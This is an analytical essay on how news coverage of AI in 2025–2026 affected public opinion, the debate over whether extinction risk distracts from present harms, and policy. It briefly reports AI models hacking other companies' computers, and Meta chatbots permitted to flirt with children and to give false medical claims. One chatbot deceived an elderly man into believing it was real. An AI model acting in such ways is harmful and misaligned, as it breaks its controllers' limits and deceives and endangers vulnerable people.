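However, a question about daily life is a poor measure of fear about extinction, because someone could expect AI to threaten humanity in the 2030s and still find it useful for writing emails. When Quinnipiac also asked directly about human survival in the September poll, 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten it, but Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for comparison.

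Questions about the speed of AI development look more promising, because several pollsters asked them in 2026. The September figures come from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. It interviewed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The earlier figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and a YouGov poll for the Economist (2026).

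| | Fieldwork in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The table shows that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast long before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but it doesn't reliably show whether opinion has changed. AP-NORC's result suggests no change when compared with Pew's, but a seven-point softening during an especially frightening month of AI news when compared with YouGov's. Pew's figure also counts people who weren't sure. Leaving them out raises it from 63% to $63/84 = 75\%$, which turns "no change" into a fall of about ten points.

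### What moved, and when

Pew has the longest run of identical questions. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share who were more concerned:

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
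| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

The one big jump in public concern came in 2023, the year of TIME's "END OF HUMANITY" cover and of many British headlines about AI's dangers. Alarming coverage could have caused the jump, but the timing fits equally well with people trying ChatGPT for themselves or hearing from a manager that it might do their job.

The flat stretch afterwards is harder to explain if the tone of the news drives opinion directly. In Sanchis's worldwide sample, the share of negative AI coverage more than doubled between 2025 and the first half of 2026, while Pew's figure rose by two points, which could be chance. One possible explanation is that news matters most while people are forming their first opinion of something. Another is that the question has an easy middle option, which 37% chose in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Answers to other questions did change.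 In the survey Gallup (2026) runs with Bentley University, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year.

YouGov has the most useful series of polls on fear of extinction itself. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 Americans how concerned they were about the possibility "that AI will cause the end of the human race". *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which YouGov published in September 2026, reports that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had hardly changed, from 45% to 44%.

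The rise can't all date from September, because YouGov had already reported in 2025 that concern about AI ending the human race was growing. Exposure to frightening news alone also doesn't explain why conservatives didn't become more worried. Allaham and colleagues found that right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-wing ones, at least until October 2024. Politics is a likelier explanation for the split. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that President Trump opposed slowing AI down. Americans often adjust their views on an issue once a president has taken a side.

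If YouGov had asked the question on 7 September and again on 21 September, and concern had risen by ten points, that would be good evidence that something in those two weeks had changed people's minds, but it wouldn't show that journalists had. Coxon's post spread widely on X, presumably to many people who never read an article about it. There was also an election campaign under way in which data centres were an issue. Even if news reports did cause the rise, readers may have been reacting to the facts in them. Someone who worries more about AI after learning that AI models broke into other companies' computers has been informed. Critics of alarmism object to how journalists frame such facts, and only an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's can isolate the effect of that framing.

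A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, would help with part of this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) could build one from its existing survey. It asked Americans the same questions about AI in the spring and again between 16 June and 19 July 2026, and its summer sample of 1,320 included people from the earlier round. If it interviewed them again, researchers could see whether those who followed the September story changed more than those who missed it. People would still have chosen their own news, but the researchers would know how worried each person was beforehand.

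### Being afraid and caring about it

The polls on extinction also disagree because pollsters ask about different things. On 10 September, YouGov's British arm asked whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). Answering that requires a judgement of probability, which a question about "concern" does not clearly require. Someone who thinks extinction would be terrible but almost impossible could honestly answer either "very concerned" or "not at all" to a question about concern.

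Poll results differ depending on whether the question is about fear or likelihood. On 16 September, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters about likelihood from 29 May to 3 June, and 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Readers learn very little from an article that quotes either figure without the question that was asked.

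The Argument's poll contains a stranger result. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and that 25% thought extinction likely but did not name it. That leaves about 2% of all voters who did both. Among those who thought extinction likely, the share who treated AI as a top issue was therefore about

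$$\frac{27 - 25}{27} \approx 7\%,$$

hardly different from the 6% among voters in general. (Rounding makes the 7% very approximate.) Jain's headline is unkind, because people may rank issues by what they think a politician can do about them. But the poll does show that frightening news could succeed in making people expect a catastrophe and still fail at agenda-setting, which concerns what they think is important. The poll predates the September warnings, which may have changed this.

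In June 2026, most people who expected AI to end the human race were paying more attention to other issues, which is a problem for the claim that talk of extinction takes attention away from everything else.

### The distraction thesis as an argument

Critics rarely spell the thesis out, but in its simplest form it has three premises:

1. Attention is limited.
2. Extinction risk and present harms compete for the same attention.
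3. When they compete, present harms lose.

A Nature editorial from June 2023 relied on something like the assumption that more talk of extinction means less attention to present harms when it urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, also quotes critics in the Washington Post who accused people worried about AI of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others".

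People, newspapers and parliaments clearly have limited attention. The premise that stories about extinction compete with stories about other AI harms is much weaker, because the limit applies to attention across all subjects. A story about extinction could replace one about interest rates. It could also interest readers who had never thought about AI, some of whom might then notice a story about face recognition. Drama does attract readers, but a wrongful arrest or a teenager's suicide is dramatic too, so present harms would not necessarily lose a competition for attention.

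*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs a more elaborate version of this argument, in which talk of extinction distracts from present harms by increasing hype about AI and investment in it, and by making technology executives more prominent in the debate. The paper's main objection is that ChatGPT offers a simpler explanation. ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rush to build more powerful systems then made people worry about extinction, so hype and fear could rise together without either causing the other. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms, but it questions whether talk of extinction gave them their platform. It also notes that companies are very concerned about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

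Some critics do not claim that one topic simply replaces another. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, write that they take long-term risks seriously but object to debates built on extreme positions such as superintelligence, which they think weaken AI governance. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that dealing with present problems would also reduce the long-term danger. Its example is AI in an autonomous nuclear strike system, where a "flawed, not-so-intelligent" program is more likely to cause a disaster than a superintelligent one.

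That example undermines the premise that present and future harms compete for attention, although Noema uses it to argue for a change of focus. If present failures can grow into catastrophes, a reporter who investigates faulty military software is covering both subjects. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues more generally that harm from existing AI systems could worsen other threats to humanity's survival. A story about either danger can then give readers a reason to care about the other. Laboratory research on superintelligence and audits of hiring software may still compete for funding.

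### Did extinction headlines lower concern about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments mainly to answer this question. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on people's ratings of present harms. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The last column adjusts it for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, and even if all were false, three or four would on average pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck.

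| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

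Six of the seven effects are positive, including the only one that clearly holds up after the adjustment (first row). If anything, reading about extinction made people think slightly worse of AI in general, which is the opposite of distracting them from other harms.

The exception is the rating of impact in the second study. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms, if they occurred, 0.42 points out of ten lower. After adjustment, the result narrowly misses the threshold for statistical significance. The distraction thesis predicts such an effect, since bias in hiring may well seem minor compared with extinction.

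The third study did not reproduce it. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 0.146, so the plausible range for the effect is

$$0.11 \pm 1.96 \times 0.146 \approx -0.18 \text{ to } +0.40.$$

In that study, any loss of concern was probably smaller than a fifth of a point. But the two estimates are 0.53 points apart, and if the true effect were the same in both studies, chance would produce a gap that wide only about once in a hundred attempts. The gap is a little less surprising than those odds suggest, because it is the widest in the table. Half the participants in the second study were British, and each participant rated one statement about present harms, whereas those in the third study rated all of them. Either difference might have contributed to the gap. The paper's title, which includes an unqualified "do not distract", is therefore stronger than the results justify, as are similar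 statements in its introduction and discussion. When Hoes and Gilardi summarize the results, they write more cautiously that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is the better wording to quote.

Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they expected both to have about the same impact. That is odd if they took the statements literally, because it is hard to see how biased software could matter as much as a catastrophe for humanity. Many people may use such scales to express general unease.

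A bigger problem with using ratings to test the thesis is that participants can give every danger ten out of ten, while the thesis is about what people do when they can't attend to everything. A question that makes people choose between dangers is a better test, and Quinnipiac's September poll included one. Even after three weeks of news about loss of control, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own.

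Other polls from that month found both kinds of worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and were also concerned about jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Ortutay and Sanders quote a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern about AI was a line of self-driving trucks on the interstate. These polls can't show how people would have answered without the September coverage, but they make it unlikely that fear of extinction had driven out all other worries.

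The experiments also compared extinction headlines with no headlines. Critics usually object that editors run stories about extinction instead of stories about present harms such as face recognition. Comparing the group that read about extinction with the group that read only about present harms could approximate that choice, but the table doesn't include that comparison.

### Newsrooms, funders and lawmakers

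*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding counts against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individual readers from other harms, but leaves open how it affects institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. An institution could neglect discrimination, for example, even if every voter remained worried about it. For the opposing view, the review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

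The best-known attempt to look beyond readers' opinions is Grunewald (2023), *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Writing in December 2023, after a year in which extinction had become a mainstream topic, Grunewald complained that people on both sides had argued about distraction without checking whether it was happening. Grunewald examined government policies, internet searches, the social media followings of AI ethics campaigners, donations to organisations working on present harms, and the history of environmentalism. Grunewald found no sign that present harms had lost attention or money, but described the conclusion only as likely.

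The hedge is needed because 2023 was also ChatGPT's first full year, and interest in everything to do with AI was growing. Even if searches about AI bias doubled that year, they might have tripled without the talk of extinction, and search data can't rule that out. The essay appeared on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom worry about extinction themselves and would welcome its conclusion. Still, anyone can check the same kinds of data, and a critic who believes that present harms lost out in 2023 should be able to say where the loss appears.

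Story counts at least put an upper limit on how much news coverage talk of extinction could have taken from other harms. Allaham and colleagues found that about 7% of the articles reporting any AI harm mentioned an existential one. If each of those articles had replaced one about a present harm, coverage of present harms would have shrunk by less than a tenth. The true loss must be smaller, since many articles mention both. But the data end in October 2024, and the counts give a front-page story and a passing remark equal weight.

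Space is scarcest at the top of a television bulletin, so when ABC and NBC led with the extinction warnings on 14 September 2026, some other story certainly moved down. With an election approaching and a war involving Iran, that story was probably not about biased software. A researcher could test whether the warnings crowded out present harms by counting stories about those harms in the weeks before and after 8 September, both in outlets that covered the warnings heavily and in outlets that barely mentioned them. If crowding out occurred, the outlets that covered the warnings heavily should have cut back more on stories about present harms.

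Research on extinction may take money from research on other AI harms, depending on who funds it. The rich donors who pay for work on extinction often choose between causes as different as AI and malaria. If one of them gives more to research on controlling superintelligence, a charity that distributes mosquito nets may get less. But if a government agency has a fixed budget for AI safety, a grant to study loss of control may come directly out of the money for studying discrimination. To distinguish these cases, one would have to know what the funder would otherwise have paid for, which total spending on each subject does not show.

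Lawmakers have the least time to spare, and talk of extinction has reached them. *Big bang, low bar* describes the subject coming up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. This shows that people worried about extinction got a hearing. To show that this distracted lawmakers from present harms, a critic would need to find a measure on those harms that stalled because legislators were occupied with extinction.

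## Does coverage move lawmakers and companies?

News coverage can change what a government or company does without changing public opinion. A reporter may reveal something that officials then act on, or weeks of heavy coverage may make it embarrassing for them to do nothing. Politicians, in turn, can influence what reporters write about.

To judge whether coverage influenced a decision, it helps to check whether the coverage came first and whether the decision-makers gave it as a reason. Neither check is conclusive. Politicians like to say they are responding to public concern, and they seldom mention private lobbying by wealthy people.

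### Meta's chatbot rules, 2025

On 14 August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed Meta's internal rules for its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The rules let a chatbot hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, give false medical information, and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, according to Dawn's syndicated copy of the report, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, which ran to more than 200 pages.

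Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said it had removed the passages about flirting with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month, so the reporting had its first effect before publication. This is unusually clear evidence of influence because Meta itself gave the order of events.

The next day Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation, according to The Guardian's *Meta faces backlash over AI policy that lets bots have ‘sensual’ conversations* (2025). He gave the Reuters story as his reason, complained on X that Meta had retracted the passages "only after Meta got CAUGHT", and demanded every draft of the rules.

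Later events are harder to credit to one article. Within two weeks of the article, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about harm to children, and Meta then said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide or romance with teenagers. In September the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to supply information about their companion chatbots, and Hawley held a hearing. But the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, had sued OpenAI in late August, and Raine's father testified at the hearing about ChatGPT, which Meta's rules don't cover.

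Reports on the same subject had drawn a weaker response a few months earlier. In April the campaign group ParentsTogether Action warned that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play, as Common Dreams recalled in August. Horwitz, then at the Wall Street Journal, reported similar behaviour, also in April, after the newspaper tested the chatbots. Meta made some changes but dismissed the tests as manufactured. The document probably made the difference, because the behaviour was already public and Meta could hardly dismiss its own rulebook as an unfair test.

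The investigation also influenced which remedy lawmakers chose. Reuters published a second story that day about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairments. He had a fatal fall while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was real. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford pointed out that Wongbandue was an adult and worried that policymakers would rely too heavily on age limits. In October Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The ban would not have helped Wongbandue, but the bill would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, which might have helped him.

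Horwitz and a colleague, Engen Tham, later won a Pulitzer for their Meta coverage, which also exposed the company's income from scam advertising. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* describes the category as recognizing sustained work on a single beat. Horwitz had reported on Meta for years. A general reporter who joined the AI beat after ChatGPT would have been much less likely to obtain the document.

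### The Dutch benefits scandal and COMPAS

Journalists call this kind of work accountability reporting, which means investigating what an institution did and publishing evidence the institution had not disclosed. Two older cases had even larger effects, one on a government and one on a field of research.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused roughly 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. The software that selected claims for inspection had used nationality as a risk factor. Reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws pursued the story from 2018, while two members of parliament questioned ministers. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. Officials and judges had also applied a harsh law without leniency, and the cabinet might have resigned over that even if the software had not been involved.

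In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Its maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were roughly correct. Mathematicians then showed that no useful score can meet both standards of fairness when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ.

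ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS changed what Wisconsin judges were told about the software. Less than two months after the analysis was published, the state's supreme court cited it in a ruling that let judges keep using the scores but required a written warning about their limits, including possible bias against minorities.

I don't see how anyone could convincingly reconcile these cases with the claim that journalism has failed on AI in general.

 

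The lesson from these three investigations is limited because each relied on records of past conduct (a rulebook, case files or court data). For loss of control, the nearest equivalent would be a company's internal logs of its safety incidents.

### From the open letters of 2023 to Bletchley Park

Heavy coverage can pressure a government even when it reveals nothing new. The best-known case began on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. Newspapers around the world covered the letter a week later, on the day the British government published a policy paper on AI. In it, the government promised a "pro-innovation" approach, proposed no new AI law and mentioned existential risk only in passing.

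On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded almost at once. He said people would be "concerned by the reports" and that he wanted to reassure them. On 7 June his government announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

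Sunak's remark is good evidence that coverage mattered, because he said he was answering worries the news had raised. But the timing suggests he did not get the idea from the newspapers. He had met the heads of the same three companies on 24 May, six days before they signed the statement, and the government's account of the meeting lists "existential threats" among the topics. He had also discussed AI with other leaders at that month's G7 summit. Eight days would have been very little time to conceive an international summit and win American support for it.

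Coverage more likely made it easier for Sunak to act on what he had already heard in private. In a speech on 26 October, he quoted the experts' May statement as a reason to take the extreme risks seriously, but added that people did not need to lose sleep over them. Newspapers had made the statement famous enough to quote, though he cited the experts rather than the press.

A newspaper essay may have had a more direct influence. In April 2023 the Financial Times published a widely read essay on "God-like AI" by Ian Hogarth, an investor. In June the UK government chose him to lead its new AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute. The essay was his best-known statement on the subject, but nobody has shown that it got him the job.

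At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "catastrophic" harm. No leading company paused training as the March letter had asked, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter came out.

More than 100 campaign groups, unions and individuals complained before the summit that it neglected people whom AI was already harming. They had a fair point about the guest list and the agenda. But Parliament did pass at least one measure on present harms in the year of the extinction letters. Britain's Online Safety Act, which made it a crime to share deepfake sexual images of someone without consent, became law on the day of Sunak's speech.

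### What changed before September 2026

Political pressure over AI was building by the spring of 2026, so the extinction warnings that September may not explain that autumn's politics. On 18 May Axios reported that more than 60 allies of President Trump, including Steve Bannon, had urged him to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release, though the White House mostly favoured light regulation. The Information reported that models such as Anthropic's Mythos alarmed bankers and intelligence agencies, while public opinion soured over jobs and electricity prices.

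Trump was then preparing an executive order on AI. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), he dropped it after calls from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, who was no longer officially Trump's AI adviser. Private access seems to have influenced Trump more than public pressure did, at least for a few weeks.

In June Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit their top models for national security checks. Associated Press' *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but accused the administration of having "belatedly discovered" a need for something it had dismantled in its first year. So government vetting was already on the agenda three months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

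### The autumn's decisions

The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The probe had begun in the summer, so September's coverage cannot have prompted it. Later in October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The coverage may have encouraged that step, but investigators often ask for testimony after requesting documents.

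The evidence from Congress is more mixed. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Hashim's publication Transformer, compares three major proposals that members had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

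That liability rule looks more like a response to the summer's hacks by AI models than to Coxon's resignation. Senator Bernie Sanders had also introduced his bill to ban superintelligence a week before the warnings. September's coverage may have added supporters or urgency, but it didn't supply the basic idea.

The November midterm elections followed the warnings, but the campaigns were largely about other issues. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, lists job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Another Transformer article, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, said AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Of the three issues, children's use of chatbots has the clearest link to earlier reporting, including the Meta investigation.

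The closest match to September's warnings came from Britain. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control of AI and that it might be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Evan Hubinger had expressed much the same fear in September, but Burnham could have learned about it without the press, because the institute that grew out of Hogarth's taskforce tests advanced models and can report its findings directly to ministers.

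| | Did September's coverage come first? | Reasons or themes | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC probe | No | Consumer protection, safety incidents | Hacks that the companies disclosed |
| Proposals in Congress | Only in part; similar demands came earlier | Testing models and blocking dangerous ones | The hacks; Democrats' hopes of a majority |
| Midterm campaigns | Only in part; they were already under way | Jobs, electricity bills, children's chatbots | Local anger at data centres; lawsuits |
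| Burnham's speech | Yes | Human control; AI that improves itself | Official advice; Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 |

Burnham promised a cabinet committee and an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", and indicated that both should come before any British AI law. His response resembles Sunak's in 2023 and fits a pattern that the political scientists Stefaan Walgrave and Peter Van Aelst discussed in 2006, in which news coverage tends to affect what politicians talk about more readily than it affects laws and budgets. A government can prepare and give a speech within days, while the story is still fresh.

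### Stories and expert information in an experiment

Nobody can observe what lawmakers and companies would have done in the autumn of 2026 without the coverage. An experiment can at least test one part of the process by comparing how well stories and expert information get lawmakers' attention.

Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe an experiment in which they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy in late 2021. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. The emails also differed in whether they stressed international competition or ethics. They then tracked who clicked on links to further material and who registered for or attended a webinar.

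Expert information increased clicks by 28% compared with the control emails, and stories increased them by 34%. These are relative increases, so the effects may be smaller than they sound. If 50 of every 1,000 offices had clicked on the control email (an invented figure), 64 would have clicked after receiving expert information and 67 after receiving a story. The gap between the two is too small to suggest that stories work better, and Schiff and Schiff conclude only that they work equally well.

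That is still surprising for such a technical subject. It suggests that a report about one wrongly arrested man can interest a legislator as much as a table of error rates. Unfortunately, it also suggests that a vivid but unfounded story, such as the one about an Air Force drone killing its operator, might interest them just as much.

However, the experiment tested emails from a think tank, not newspaper articles, and a click doesn't show how a legislator will vote. In 2021 most state legislators had also thought little about AI, and their parties had not given them a position to follow. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Schiff later surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to find out how new issues become partisan. Once an issue becomes partisan, a story that used to interest both parties may persuade only one of them.

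### The president's new name for AI

On 22 September 2026, two weeks after Coxon resigned, Trump gave reporters a different AI story when he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would officially rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He said the old name made it sound "fake". The same day, an official told diplomats who deal with international organisations to change every reference in their documents, according to *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (Lee, 2026).

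A week later, an executive order extended the change to all federal agencies. The White House presented the order alongside an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, points out that the order renames AI "super intelligence" but keeps its existing legal definition. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which includes programs that recommend films. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence in the much stronger sense that researchers use. A voter who hears both uses could easily conclude that Sanders wants to ban film recommendations, or that superintelligence has already arrived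 and turned out to be harmless.

The White House told Newsweek that the new name reflects the technology's "full promise and opportunities" (Silverman, 2026, *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI"*). *Trump Declares War on Two Words in Bizarre Spat With Murdoch Paper* (Rosciglione, 2026) attributes the change to Trump's hope of repairing AI's image amid a backlash over data centres and rapid progress. If so, bad publicity led the president to change the technology's name rather than his policy. The two explanations are compatible, since a government usually stresses a product's promise when the public has begun to doubt it.

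Newsrooms mostly refused to use Trump's replacement for the term "artificial intelligence". On 27 October he attacked the Wall Street Journal for continuing to write "artificial intelligence" and called people who use the phrase "THE ENEMY". On 28 November he complained that Shannon Bream of Fox News kept saying "artificial", and announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would soon make his replacement term mandatory. Bream kept saying "AI" on air the next day, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Orwellian Effort To Force A ‘Mandatory’ AI Rebrand* (2026). Her colleague Brit Hume replied that Americans are free to call it what they like.

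The resistance crossed party lines. *Trump Demands 'Super Intelligence' Mandate* (Charles, 2026) also quotes Fox Business correspondent Charles Gasparino and former Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene against the idea. Wright attacked it in *Trump's Push to Rename AI Becomes a Free Speech Issue* (2026), published in the conservative National Review. Even the pro-Trump channel Newsmax had not adopted the term by early November, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026).

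The Stochastic Parrot's *A term push hit the Sunday shows; the word did not move* (2026) compared nine newsrooms that weekend and found that none had changed its wording. The site is run by software that could not locate two of its 13 quotations, so its count is weak evidence, though it matches the other reports.

Refusing could still have consequences. The administration had barred the Associated Press from some White House events after it declined to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America", and Newsroom America relays MIT Technology Review's concern that "super intelligence" could become another loyalty test. Bloomberg reported that the SEC might act against listed companies that use other words in their filings. That is less obviously a threat to journalists. The owners of Fox News and the Wall Street Journal are listed, but a rule about their filings would not cover what Bream says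 on television.

Companies had more to gain from adopting Trump's term, "superintelligence", but few used it consistently. On the earnings calls that CNBC analysed, only Zuckerberg and Musk used it regularly, while executives at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet said "AI". Government officials complied more readily. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, used the term seven times in one CNBC interview, as Gilmour (2026) noted in *Andrew Ross Sorkin Trolls DNI Clayton for Parroting Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Line*.

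Trump was much more successful at getting reporters to write about the name than to use it. The presenter Andrew Ross Sorkin ended his interview with Clayton by asking, half joking, whether OpenAI would have to change its name. Clayton was a possible choice to run the government's AI policy, and Sorkin could have used the question to ask what that policy would be.

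## What has been tried to improve AI reporting?

People who try to improve AI reporting usually start with the fault that bothers them most. Academics who dislike hype have written checklists, while donors who worry about advanced AI have paid for more reporters. Fixing one fault may not fix another, and can even make it worse.

### Eighteen pitfalls

Two months before ChatGPT appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* (2022). They had noticed that many articles misled readers in similar ways, so they analysed more than 50 from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat and listed the recurring faults. They don't report how many articles had each fault, so readers can't tell from the list which faults are common.

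Four of the pitfalls are misleading comparisons between AI and people, such as likening software to a brain or illustrating it with a humanoid robot. Six are exaggerated, false or untestable claims. Two concern self-interest: treating a company's staff as neutral, and reusing its publicity material. The last six hide a system's limitations, for example by leaving them until the end of the article or by ignoring the people whose work keeps the system running.

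Kapoor and Narayanan found 19 faults in a 2019 New York Times article about Bakpax, a program for marking schoolwork. Company spokespeople had supplied almost all of the information. Bakpax closed in 2022, but this proves little because many start-ups close. Their stronger example is a CNN article whose headline suggested that AI might diagnose disease as well as specialists. The study behind it had found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices, and an expert quoted at the end of the article called this the study's real message.

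To see how the list works, take an invented article from 2026 about the launch of an AI agent that prepares company accounts.

| Line of the article, paraphrased | Pitfalls | What the reporter could do |
|---|---|---|
| Headline: meet the accountant that never sleeps (with a picture of a robot at a desk) | Suggestive imagery; comparison with human skills | Show the program's screen and name the tasks it does |
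| The agent will change offices as electricity changed factories | Hyperbole; comparison with historical transformations | Cut it, or report what one customer has saved |
| It scores 94%, against 91% for human accountants | Performance numbers without caveats | Ask who chose the test and how many accounts it covered |
| The chief executive and an early investor praise it | Treating interested people as neutral | Phone an accountant who has no stake in it |
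| It closed a client's books over a weekend on its own | Attributing agency to AI; downplaying human labour | Find out who checked the books on Monday |
| Last paragraph: a "sceptic" warns that it sometimes invents invoices | Limitations de-emphasised; "skeptics" framing | Move this to the top and ask how often it happens |
| Left out: an outside tester has tried a much better version, which is not yet on sale | None | Report it, and explain what the tester did |

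The third line shows why the caveats matter. If the agent and the accountants each worked on 100 separate sets of accounts, the plausible range for the gap between them, in percentage points, is

$$3 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{100} + \frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{100}} \approx 3 \pm 7.$$

The accountants could easily be the better of the two.

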